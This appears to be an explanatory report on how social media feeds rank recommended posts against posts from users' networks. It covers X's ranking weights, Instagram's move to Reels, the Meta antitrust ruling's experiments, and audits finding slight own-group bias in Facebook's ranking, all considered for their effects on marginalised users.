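# Feed ranking for marginalised users: recommended posts versus posts from people they know

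## How a feed is ranked and what marginalised users may need from it

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Network posts, which platforms also label "connected" or "in-network", come from accounts the user has followed, befriended or joined. Recommended posts ("unconnected" or "out-of-network") come from accounts the user never chose, and a ranking system inserts them because it predicts that they will hold the user's attention. The mix of the two differs between platforms and has changed over time. Instagram's has shifted heavily towards recommended video.

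Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in its *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* that it ranks posts because so many people joined and shared so much that most users could no longer see everything they cared about. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy argue in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that companies tune feeds for time spent, interaction and return visits because those figures represent the attention they sell to advertisers. The usual method is engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will watch, like, comment on or share them.

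The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It has its own bias, towards accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed as giving each followed account visibility in proportion to how much it posts, so a friend who writes once a week is barely visible next to a news outlet that posts every hour.

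Marginalised users are people whose group, defined for example by race, caste, religion, gender, sexuality or disability, has less power or fewer members in a society. A deaf adult with a large signing community and a gay teenager in a village have little reason to want the same feed. Researchers have designed few feed experiments around such groups, so most of the evidence comes from general samples of users, and conclusions about minorities are often inferences.

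### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

Ranking starts with gathering candidate posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a system that collects posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, while a different system handles suggested content. Instagram also separates the two, and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* covers only the recommendation part, which draws on a portion of the platform's public posts. X puts both kinds through one ranking system. According to the description that accompanies its code (X, 2026), the posts come from a store of recent posts from followed accounts and a search across posts from everyone else. The search turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A stranger's post that a friend has liked or commented on falls between the two kinds, but it counts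 as a recommended post because the user never chose its author.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked or muted authors and posts containing muted words. A post left out of the pool at this stage is not ranked later, however well it would have scored. This may put small communities at a disadvantage. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes a "popularity bias" in recommendation, where material with broad appeal collects more likes and views, which gives the system more evidence in its favour. A post in a minority language or about a rare disability starts with less of this evidence.

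A model then estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X's description lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model bases these estimates on the user's past behaviour and on the behaviour of other people it treats as similar.

The system then combines the predictions into one score, usually a weighted sum:

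S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform's designers give it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses this formula with four actions to simulate X's ranker. Unwelcome actions such as blocking carry negative weights. Many platforms also subtract for suspected clickbait or fake accounts, so the sum rarely reflects engagement alone.

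X published its ranking weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. Outsiders cannot confirm that the company's servers run the published version. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of that action, and reports are very rare, so one actual report does not cancel 468 likes. The weights also change, so any study of a feed describes it only for the month studied. According to *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading by another user, Mick, by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

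In the final stage, platforms adjust posts' scores and add advertisements, and sometimes posts that staff have decided to promote. According to JOPR, X lowers the scores of posts from strangers and of repeated posts by one author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%), selects 50 posts from a few thousand and shows 35.

### Where a designer can favour the network

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 8 and a long view at 4, and has two candidate posts for the top of someone's feed.

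| Invented post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(long view) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.46 |
| Stranger's video | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.90 |

The user is more likely to like the photo than the video, and four times as likely to comment on it. The video still scores much higher, because long views contribute 0.80 of its 0.90 total.

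One remedy is to multiply the scores of recommended posts by a number below 1. The photo, which scores 0.46, would rank above the video, which scores 0.90, only if the multiplier were below about 0.51. On JOPR's reading, X's multiplier is 0.75, which would leave the video ahead at 0.675. The same 0.75 applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. This could matter to a small community, since reposting is one of the main ways members share each other's words.

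A designer can instead raise the weight of an action when the two people know each other. X did this in July 2026 for users who follow each other. As JOPR reads the code, a bonus raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between these users. If the invented platform also quadrupled its comment weight for friends, from 8 to 32, the photo would score 0.94 and win without a discount on strangers' posts. But the gain goes to friends whose posts invite comment. If the photo's comment probability were 0.005, like the video's, its boosted score would be only 0.46.

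Changing the weights can have the same effect without any rule about who knows whom. If the weight on long views is cut from 4 to 1, the photo scores 0.31 and the video 0.30. So a platform that rewards viewing time also affects how posts from friends rank against posts from strangers, even if nobody there intended it. Designers can go further and score posts on something other than engagement, such as what users say they value.

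With a quota, the two posts no longer compete with each other. If every second slot is reserved for posts from the network, the photo competes only with other network posts. A designer can also favour network posts as early as the gathering stage. In the simulations in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), some feeds put followed accounts' posts first among the candidates before applying any ranking rule.

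Finally, a platform can give each kind of post its own tab. X has a "Following" feed beside "For You", and Instagram has Explore, a section for discovering new material. Hundreds of millions of people visit Explore daily, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). Users can choose between tabs, but much still depends on which one opens first, which on X is "For You".

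### Why a click can differ from a want

All of this assumes that the predicted actions stand for something the user wants. They often do, but a single action can reveal little. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, describes a user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The recorded signal is the same whether he enjoys such videos and would like more, hated the one he watched, or wasn't watching at all because his spouse was talking to him. It is also the same if the video only caught his eye and he has no preference between the two, would rather have had the one he skipped, or thinks both a waste of time.

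Brown describes the problem using second-order desires, the desires a person endorses on reflection. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Behaviour reveals, at best, first-order desires such as wanting the cigarette. Learning about second-order desires requires asking people, and researchers call the answers stated preferences.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study that compared the For You and Following feeds of 715 randomly selected X users, who also completed a survey of their personal values. The study found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them. Stanford HAI does not break the result down for any marginalised group. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that Meta's engineers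 collected thousands of survey responses a day from viewers, and that traditional rules for inferring interests were right only 48.3% of the time.

This confusion can be particularly unpleasant for a marginalised user. If she stops at a post insulting her religion, reads the replies and writes one to correct a falsehood, she produces a long view and a comment. Under the invented weights above, both would count in favour of showing her more such posts. She could press "not interested", which would weigh heavily on X, but she would have to do this while she is the one under attack.

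Other people's clicks also shape her feed and her audience. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, suspected that highly opinionated users interact more and so have disproportionate influence over which posts rank highly. This is their impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how a formula that adds up actions would work. Habit and prejudice could affect ranking in the same way. If people scroll past friends from another group without much thought, a model will come to predict that they are uninterested in those friends.

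Asking people what they want to see is an imperfect solution. Their answers may describe the person they would like to be, and averaging survey responses can hide a small group's preferences just as averaging clicks can.

### Wellbeing, reach and community cohesion

Whether a feed serves marginalised users depends on which outcome one looks at, and three recur in the research.

Wellbeing is how people feel and how their lives are going by their own account. Researchers measure it with survey questions on mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life, and many experiments report the change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and one of 0.5 SD is moderate. Suppose a new feed improves the mood of 95% of users by 0.05 SD and worsens it by 0.4 SD for the remaining 5%, all from one minority. The average effect is a gain of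 about 0.03 SD, so reporting only the average would make the change look harmless.

An account's reach is how many people see its posts and who those people are. Platforms log views exactly, while outsiders rely on public counts, test accounts or volunteers who share what appeared in their feeds. It also helps to know how evenly a platform spreads views across posts. The extremes are one viewer for each post and one post with all the viewers, and real platforms fall somewhere between.

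The "which people" part of the definition matters a great deal for marginalised users. A view count doesn't distinguish a thousand people who share a poster's situation from a thousand inclined to mock, harass or report her. Being shown to the second group is hostile visibility, and engagement-based ranking has no obvious defence against it. All fifteen actions in X's description are things the viewer might do. The negative terms push a post away from viewers who would block its author, which protects those viewers. But someone who enjoys jeering at strangers may be unlikely to block anyone and very likely to reply, and a predicted reply raises the score.

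Strangers are also the easiest part of an audience to lose. On JOPR's reading, X applies two sets of visibility rules, and 26 of the checks on a recommended post don't apply when the viewer follows the author. An aggressive spam filter that misjudges someone's posts can therefore stop new people from seeing them without her followers noticing.

Community cohesion is how much members of a group keep seeing, replying to and supporting one another. Possible measures include the share of members' feeds that comes from other members, replies and mutual follows among members over time, and survey questions about belonging. Cohesion is the hardest of the three to test because a change to one user's feed can alter what that user's contacts receive or do. An ordinary randomised experiment, which gives some users a new feed and leaves the rest with the old one, can miss this network effect. Suppose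 the new feed shows Amina fewer of her friend Bilal's posts, so she replies to him less. Bilal has the old feed, but he is lonelier too, so comparing the two groups will understate the harm.

### Trusted contacts and people not yet met

Marginalised users may need two things from a feed that pull against each other.

Marginalised users may need a feed to keep them in contact with people they already trust. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, gave a similar reason for the July 2026 boost to mutual followers. In a statement quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, he wrote that friends had been appearing too rarely in the replies and that the reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". He also expected the change to help clusters form around shared interests. Bier was describing users in general and offered no figures,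 but a group that attracts abuse has more to lose when strangers crowd out friends.

Users who follow few people from their own minority can easily lose contact with them. For example, a hypothetical user follows 300 accounts, 12 of them from her own minority, and all 300 post equally often. A 35-post feed drawn only from these accounts would contain 1.4 posts from that minority on average. If recommended posts from outside the minority filled half the slots, the average would drop to 0.7, and many visits to the app would show her none.

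The other need is discovery. Someone with no similar people nearby may have a network of relatives, classmates and colleagues, and a feed that favours this network will keep showing them posts from the same people. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. He also warns of the risk of being misled, using an invented character, Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts for conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one, when the system may only have detected her neighbourhood. House's experience and this thought experiment show that recommendations can prompt or mislead self-discovery, but not how often they do either.

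The people in a user's network are not always people they trust. A gay teenager whose contacts are all family and schoolmates may face hostility from them and be safer among strangers. The balance also changes over time. A recommended post can introduce someone worth following, whose later posts are then network posts, so a user might reasonably want many strangers in the first month and few after a year. JOPR found an optional setting in X's code, switched off by default, that would do the reverse by applying a multiplier of 0.00001 to recommended posts for brand-new users. This would remove almost all strangers' posts from the feed when an isolated newcomer has the fewest other ways of finding anyone.

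An isolated person can discover a post only if its author is visible to strangers. The ranker that shows the post to a lonely teenager may also show it to the author's harassers, and no personal setting resolves this problem.

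## Instagram's move from friends' photos to recommended video

Instagram began in 2010 as an app for editing photos and scrolling through photos from accounts the user followed. Americans now spend most of their time on it watching Reels, short videos from strangers that an AI system selects for each viewer. Instagram introduced Reels in 2020 to stop its users leaving for TikTok, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a ruling in an antitrust case against Meta. In the summer of 2022, many users objected to the shift to recommended video, and Instagram briefly scaled it back.

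### The retreat of July 2022

At the time, Instagram was adding more recommended posts to people's feeds, and these replaced posts from accounts they followed (Gruber, 2022). It was also testing a full-screen feed on a limited number of users, who moved through it one item at a time, as on TikTok. Critics included Kylie Jenner, Kim Kardashian and the signers of a Change.org petition (Silicon Republic, *Instagram rolls back some features that make app more like TikTok*, 2022).

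Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, at first stood by the changes. In a video he promised to keep supporting photos but predicted that "more and more of Instagram is going to become video over time", as 9to5Mac (2022) reported. On 27 July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company planned to more than double the amount of AI-recommended content in Instagram's feed. The next day Meta's press office said in a post, reproduced by Social Media Today, that a new recommendation model had raised watch time in Facebook's Reels player by 15%.

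That same day, Mosseri told Platformer, in *Instagram walks back its changes*, that Instagram would phase out the full-screen test within two weeks and temporarily show fewer recommended posts. He said people were frustrated with the new design and the usage data wasn't good. He conceded less on recommendations, admitting that the algorithm was, in Fortune's (2022) words, "not up to scratch", but refusing to tell Platformer how large the cut would be. According to Romper, Instagram would keep the share down only until it was "much more confident" in its recommendations.

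Instagram dropped one design and postponed the rest of its move to recommended video. The court found that between February 2023 and January 2025, the share of Americans' Instagram time spent on Reels more than tripled, while the share spent on friends' content fell by more than a third.

### Why a still image loses reach

A feed can reduce the reach of photos without any rule against them. Suppose a mutual-aid group for disabled people posts infographics, and each of its followers scrolls past 40 posts a day, 36 of them from accounts they follow. The platform then shows more posts from strangers, and the 36 falls to 24. If the group's share of the posts from followed accounts stays the same, it loses a third of its views among its followers.

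A group that posts videos loses just as many views from its own followers, but it can gain views from other accounts' followers through the 12 slots that now go to recommended posts. If the platform fills those slots with Reels, the infographic can't appear in them, and views move from accounts that post stills to accounts that post video. A ranking formula that favours longer viewing times adds to the loss for accounts that post stills, since someone can read a good infographic in five seconds.

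Activists have practical reasons to use still images. One person can make an infographic in an evening, and it can hold an address, a date and a list of rights that a reader can save or forward. A video takes longer to make and may require a face and a voice, which someone who fears harassment or deportation has reason to keep off the internet. Activists also need their posts to be seen on time. If a follower sees the notice of a vigil two days late, the platform still counts her as reached, even though the notice no longer helps the group.

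Recommended video can also help a new community account, which has few followers to lose, by showing its posts to people who have never heard of it. Whether the account gains overall depends on which strangers see the video.

### The claim about women of colour

Ankolika De, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, claims in *Instagram versus Women of Color* (2023) that the change fell hardest on women of colour. She writes that they had used Instagram to protest, share information and support one another, and that they were "especially resistant" to the new recommendations because these buried posts that didn't suit the system. She also writes that users could now see important posts from their own network only if those posts were Reels. This is too strong, because photos remained in the feed, though they made up a smaller share of it.

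De's paper is a proposal for a study and has no findings. She planned to interview women of colour who use Instagram, recruiting some of them through other participants. She also planned to collect posts over two months under hashtags such as #blackwomen and #womenofcolorentrepreneurs, choosing fifty videos at random for each hashtag. The interviews could show how the change felt to these women and what they did about it, but not whether they lost more than other users, because the plan has no comparison group and no figures for reach before and after the change.

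De's evidence for the complaint of suppression also predates the change. She cites a 2020 Guardian article about Instagram's removal of a Black model's photo, and other work that found platforms wrongly flagged posts by transgender and Black users. Both concern moderators or moderation software taking posts down, whereas the 2022 dispute was about how high permitted posts rank. People whose posts had been removed had good reason to distrust a new algorithm, and this may explain some of the resistance De describes, but it isn't evidence of what the new algorithm did.

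De's later *Platform Discourses and User Experiences* (2026) describes a project on users at the margins who depend on platforms for visibility, coordination and income, and argues that updates can constrain their practices or make them invisible. The project concerns platforms in general and doesn't settle what happened on Instagram in 2022. Souza, Lutz and Turner (2025), in *Mediating The Marginal*, come closer to measuring visibility. From a quantitative analysis of LGBTQ+ content on Instagram, they conclude that marginalised people have become more visible on social media, but that this visibility increasingly depends on conforming to normative ideals. Their study suggests that recommendation can favour some members of a minority over others. But it covers sexuality and gender identity, and which posts get chosen, so it can't confirm De's claim about race or the loss of reach.

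The evidence for particular harm to women of colour is therefore weak, though the idea is plausible. Testing it would require reach figures from before and after the change for accounts that differ in who runs them and what they post. If women of colour lost more reach than white women who posted the same mix of photos and videos, the likely cause would be how the system ranks them or how other users respond to them. If both groups lost the same reach when they posted the same mix, but women of colour posted more photos overall, the cause would be the preference for video, and Instagram could undo the harm by showing more photos.

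### How much of the feed still comes from friends

Meta has published more figures for Facebook than for Instagram. In August 2021, Anna Stepanov, a product director at Meta, wrote in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that 57% of the posts people saw in Facebook's News Feed came from family and friends. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) shows a very different feed in the United States.

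| Source of posts viewed in Facebook's Feed | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Pages and public accounts the user follows | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Recommended ("unconnected") posts | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other, including logging errors | 12.8% | 13.8% |

The fall from 57% to 19.2% is uncertain because the two figures may not count the same thing. Stepanov doesn't define "family and friends". The 2026 report puts each view in only one category. Under the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, anything the system classes as recommended is counted as recommended. Otherwise, a friend's post in a shared group counts as a friend's post. Meta also warns that its definitions may change and that historical comparisons "may be imperfect".

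The fall is still between 9 and 38 percentage points, depending on what the 2021 figure included, and is probably nearer the top of that range. If the 2021 figure somehow included every post from joined groups, the matching figure for early 2026 would be about 33.5%. If it also included followed Pages, which would be an odd use of "family and friends", the matching figure would be 48.1%. The fall would disappear only if the 2021 figure also included much of the "other" category.

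Network posts as a whole still got more views than recommended posts in Facebook's Feed, 48.1% against 39.0% in the first quarter, with a slightly wider gap in the second. This matters for marginalised users because network posts include those from groups they have joined, such as a support group for people with a rare illness, even if they have befriended none of the members. Meta's summary describes posts without links from friends or joined groups as "by far" the most common experience, but its table shows that these made up 33.0% of views in the first quarter, against 38.8% for recommended posts without links.

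The report also covers only the Feed and leaves out what people watch elsewhere in the app, which is why the court's figures for time are lower. Judge James Boasberg found that in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of posts in Facebook's Feed and 5% in Instagram's. In another Meta document, the Facebook share was 25%, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared. The time figures cover content from friends, so they are a poor measure of the time users spend on posts from a local mosque or a deaf artist they follow but have never met.

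Meta attributes the decline to friends posting less. On a given day, about 1 in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post to the Feed. On Instagram, perhaps 1 in 30 or 40 does, though about 1 in 7 posts a Story, which disappears after a day. People have moved to private messages and group chats. According to an internal Instagram presentation, ranking was "unlikely" to have caused the decline, and the company was running out of friends' posts to show.

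That explanation probably accounts for much of the change, but ranking and posting are hard to separate. Someone whose photos reach fewer friends gets fewer replies, and so has less reason to post again. Boasberg himself wrote that the other changes, including AI recommendation, both caused the new reluctance to post in public and were reinforced by it. The move to group chats also favours people who already know one another. A newly disabled person, for example, can't ask to join a chat she has never heard of.

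### What Meta's experiments measured

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' posts, which users said in surveys they wanted more of. Boasberg rejected this, largely because of experiments Meta had run on its own users. He published the ruling on 18 November 2025 with almost all of the paragraph on those experiments blacked out, as Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* showed. The court restored the results in a version filed on 2 December. Some passages about rivals are still blacked out in that version, including most of the results of Snapchat's survey of its users, which Boasberg cites as evidence that people treat TikTok as a substitute for friends' content.

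In one experiment, Facebook increased the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20% and reduced it by 20% in others'. Time spent on Facebook was "virtually unchanged" in both groups. The change was small. If friends supplied 15 of every 100 posts, a 20% increase would raise that to 18 and a 20% cut would lower it to 12. The ruling reports no other outcome for this experiment, such as satisfaction, loneliness or replies between friends.

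In the other experiment, Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results. The users with Reels also spent less time in Instagram's main feed and slightly less on Stories, where they would have seen friends' posts. This may be the ruling's most important finding for community cohesion, since some of the extra viewing seems to have replaced time they would have spent on posts from people they knew.

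The Reels test compared the app with and without Reels, which changed the format of posts, their source and the way users scrolled all at once. We therefore can't tell from it whether users wanted posts from strangers or just video. The test could also miss a network effect. If people with Reels posted less for their friends, the control group's feeds would have become duller too, and this would account for part of the gap between the groups.

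Trial testimony about a third experiment complicates the case for favouring friends' posts. Lauren Feiner, reporting from the courtroom for The Verge, describes a 2021 Facebook test that led people to share more original posts but spend less time on the app. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, testified that people also opened the app less often and that its score for "meaningful social interaction" fell. One interpretation is that the extra posts from friends pushed out things people cared about more, such as posts from a support group. The details remain secret, so this is only a possibility, but it is a serious one for marginalised users, because a rule that favours friends can crowd out a group that a user joined for help her friends could not give.

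The ruling does not break down any of these results by race, religion, sexuality or disability. The average could have shown no change even if a minority badly missed its friends' posts.

### Whether time spent shows what users want

Boasberg concluded that "what users really seem to want is Reels", whatever they might say in surveys. He had stronger evidence than the time figures alone. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the apps, so the move to them cost Meta money in the short term, and a company with a captive audience would be unlikely to accept that loss to promote something users disliked. Many users had also left for TikTok before Meta copied it. People who had Reels were less likely to quit Instagram, which would be surprising if the videos had merely annoyed them.

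The objection is that time spent measures attention, which is a poor guide to value, just as clicks are a poor guide to what people want. A photo of a friend's new baby may take three seconds to see and be the best thing in the feed that day. Someone may also want to check on friends quickly and then leave, but judged by time spent, that visit would be a failure. Before the court released the results, Pixel Envy suspected that Meta's experiments had gathered mainly quantitative data, and described what the company had built as "personalized television". Boasberg accepted part of the objection when he calculated market shares, calling time "an imperfect yardstick" because watching a video takes longer than scrolling past a picture. He did not apply the same caution to the Reels experiment, where it seems to matter just as much.

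Boasberg found that users dislike ads, yet when Meta tested removing every ad from Facebook, the time people spent there rose by only 7%. He concluded that the dislike is slight, which fits with evidence from Europe, where fewer than 0.01% of users have paid for the ad-free version. But the test could also mean that time spent on an app responds weakly to things people care about. If so, we can't infer much about whether users were glad to see more friends' posts from the fact that time spent stayed flat when Facebook showed 20% more of them.

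That result can also support showing people more posts from friends. If 20% more of these posts barely reduced the time people spent on Facebook, a platform could use them to keep communities in touch with little loss of activity. Meta's staff thought the supply of such posts would be the obstacle. They wrote that increasing them further was "almost impossible", though the same presentation reports the experiment in which Facebook had done so for some users.

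When Boasberg suggested at trial that the feed had followed its users, the FTC's economic expert, Scott Hemphill, replied that Meta decides which posts people see, according to Feiner's report. Users choose what to watch from the posts a feed offers, so their behaviour can't show much about posts it didn't offer. The lower rate of quitting is also weak evidence of what users want, particularly marginalised users, because someone whose only contact with other trans people in her region is an Instagram account may stay however much she dislikes the rest of the app.

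In the FTC's appeal, the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) raises a related objection. It argues that Boasberg measured what people switch to in a market that Meta may already have monopolised. A monopolist raises prices or lowers quality as far as customers will tolerate, and at that point even weak substitutes start to attract them. By the same reasoning, the fact that people left a feed already short of friends' posts for TikTok does not show what they would have done with a better feed. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) also objects to the weight the court gave to shifts in users' time.

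The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August, when the appeal court had not yet scheduled oral argument. Even a reversal might leave the findings about friends' posts in place, because appeal judges would probably overturn findings of fact only for clear error, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). The legal question was whether Meta holds a monopoly today, so the ruling doesn't settle whether its feed serves some users badly.

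### Choosing sources and choosing topics

Meta has since offered users some control, in different forms on its two main apps. Facebook has a Friends tab that shows only friends' posts and, at the time of the trial, carried no ads. The tab restores one kind of network post for anyone who opens it. *FTC v. Meta*, a collection of reports from the trial, records Boasberg's concern that Facebook could cut friends' posts further in the main feed and tell anyone who complained to use the tab. Use of TikTok's Friends tab suggests that few people would use it. TikTok users spend about 1% of their time watching videos there, though the app has never been mainly a place for friends.

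Instagram's newer control, "Your Algorithm", lets users adjust their recommendations by topic. TechWyse's *Instagram Gives Users More Control Over The Feed Algorithm* gives the example of someone who watches three clips about home renovation while helping a friend move and doesn't want months of them afterwards. She can now correct the recommendations herself, which is better than hoping they will change on their own. The control adds stated preferences to a system that otherwise relies mostly on behaviour. It could also help an isolated user, if she can ask for a subject that nobody around her talks about.

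However, choosing a topic doesn't specify the attitude that posts take towards it. A Muslim user who asks for more posts about Islam might receive Ramadan recipes, sermons or attacks on Muslims, depending on how finely the system sorts posts. Choosing topics also doesn't bring back network posts, unless a friend happens to post about the chosen subject. If half of a user's feed is strangers' cooking videos and she asks for disability rights instead, half of her feed will still come from strangers.

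## Group bias in Facebook's ranking of friends' posts

A feed that shows only friends' posts doesn't give every friend an equal chance of being seen. If a user's friends publish 300 posts between her visits and she reads 40, the ranking system still decides which friends she hears from. In 2020, Agan, Davenport and colleagues checked whether Facebook's system favoured people of the user's own race or religion. They found that it did, by a little over one place in a list of 60 (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023).

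### The audits in the United States and India

The researchers paid 662 US Facebook users $20 each for a video call of about an hour. Each user shared their screen and scrolled through the first 60 posts that weren't ads, rating each one from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An assistant noted the order of the posts and the apparent race of each author. Neither the users nor the assistants knew that the study was about bias. The users were 27 years old on average and 68% were women. By the assistants' judgement, about 41% were Asian, 40% white, 9% Hispanic and 9% Black, or only about 60 Black users.

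Posts by someone of the user's own race counted as own-group, and all others as out-group. The analysis covered 28,747 posts by people, excluding companies, and adjusted for the user's rating of how much they wanted to see each post. Own-group posts ranked 1.19 places higher than out-group posts with the same rating. This shift is small, but the ratings also had only a modest effect. A post rated one standard deviation (SD) higher ranked 1.69 places higher, so sharing the user's race had about the same effect as a rating 0.7 SD higher. Sharing the user's race raised a post's chance of appearing in the top ten from about 17% to 19%.

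The researchers repeated the audit in India with about 200 users recruited through colleges. They defined the groups by religion, which assistants judged from names. Muslims made up 30% of the sample, about twice their share of the population. Posts by people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher, but they were hardly any more likely to reach the top ten, so the difference was probably mostly further down the feed, where fewer people scroll.

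The table shows how many places own-group authors gained in each audit. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty in each estimate.

| Audit | Posts in News Feed | Suggested friends |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

These are averages over all users. Agan and colleagues don't give separate results for Black and white Americans, or for Hindus and Muslims, so the bias may be stronger for one group than for the other. Some of the posts (36.5% in the US) came from groups the user had joined, and the user may never have met their authors.

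Even if the bias were equally strong in every feed, it would disadvantage minority users more. Suppose a Black user has 60 white friends and 40 Black friends, while a white user has 90 white friends and 10 Black friends. If every feed ranks out-group posts 1.2 places lower, the Black user's posts drop in 60 feeds and the white user's in only 10. But the bias also favours the Black user's posts in the feeds of their 40 Black friends, so it could strengthen community cohesion while reducing a minority's reach among everyone else.

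### Why suggested friends showed no tilt

Facebook also ranks potential new friends in a list called People You May Know. The researchers asked 436 of the US users to rate how familiar they were with the people in 60 of these suggestions. They detected no bias, and the US estimate rules out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

Agan and colleagues think the difference arises because users react to posts quickly and with little thought but take more care over whom to befriend, so the system that suggests friends learns from better evidence. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents described their choices of friends as more deliberate than their reactions to posts, by 0.22 SD on a combined index.

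The comparison between News Feed and suggested friends is limited, partly because recognising someone isn't the same as wanting them as a friend. Reweighting the US sample to match the population raised the estimate for suggested friends to 0.35 places, with a standard error of 0.45, which is too imprecise to exclude a bias as large as News Feed's. The Indian data can't rule out a bias of about 0.84 places. The audits also examined only the order of the suggestions. If Facebook had left most out-group candidates off the list, the order of the remaining ones could still look fair.

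### From hurried clicks to biased rankings

To explain the News Feed result, Agan and colleagues model how people click. In their model, u is a post's value to the user, and g is 1 for an out-group author and 0 for an own-group author. The chance of a click is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, applied to u(1 − b·g). The model assumes that the bias, b, is larger when people choose in a hurry.

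A user who values a post at u = 1 has a 0.73 chance of clicking on it if the author belongs to the user's own group. If the author belongs to another group, the chance falls to 0.71 when the user chooses carefully (b = 0.1) and to 0.67 when the user is hurried (b = 0.3). The user values the post equally in all three cases, but a system that ranks by clicks would treat the out-group author's post as less wanted.

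The formula penalises out-group posts only when u, the post's value, is positive. At u = 0, the chance of a click is 0.5 whoever wrote the post. At u = −1 with b = 0.3, the chance is higher for an out-group post (0.33) than for an in-group post (0.27). People click on far fewer than half of the posts they scroll past, so u would usually be negative and the formula would usually favour the out-group. Subtracting the bias from the post's value, as in u − b·g, would avoid this problem and keep the basic idea.

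A ranking system can also spread the bias, because it predicts how a user will respond to a post partly from other people's clicks on similar posts. Suppose eight out of ten users click on 10% of posts from either group, while the other two click on 10% of own-group posts and 5% of out-group posts. The average click rates across all ten users are then 10% for own-group posts and 9% for out-group posts. A system that ranks all ten feeds by these averages will put own-group posts first for everyone, including the eight users who showed no bias.

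Pooling can also enlarge the bias. Much of a post's appeal comes from things the system can't measure, such as a private joke, and these usually matter far more than the author's group. Agan and colleagues simulate a case in which own-group posts have a click rate only 0.01 higher on average than out-group posts. Click rates also vary with features the system can observe (SD 0.01) and with others it can't (SD 0.05). If the system ranked posts by their true click rates, an own-group post would outrank an out-group post about 55% of the time. If it could use only the author's group and the observable features, this would rise to about 76%, with no increase in users' prejudice.

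### Choosing films in a hurry

The audits couldn't show that hurry caused the bias, so the researchers tested this in an online experiment. They asked 981 Americans, recruited to match the country's racial mix, to choose four films from 42 recommendations. Each recommendation carried a real review and a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. About half the participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds. The rest had 15 minutes and a slower clock. In this experiment, a reviewer counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender.

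Hurried participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For unhurried participants, the difference was about 1 point. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, while the algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

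A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the effect of hurry on people's choices. Hurried men preferred own-group recommenders by 0.5 points and the others by 0.8, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommenders, by 3.3 places when trained on the hurried men's choices and by 1.9 when trained on the others'. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can magnify a bias too small to detect in the clicks. But the algorithms may also have learned chance patterns that might not appear in a different sample of men.

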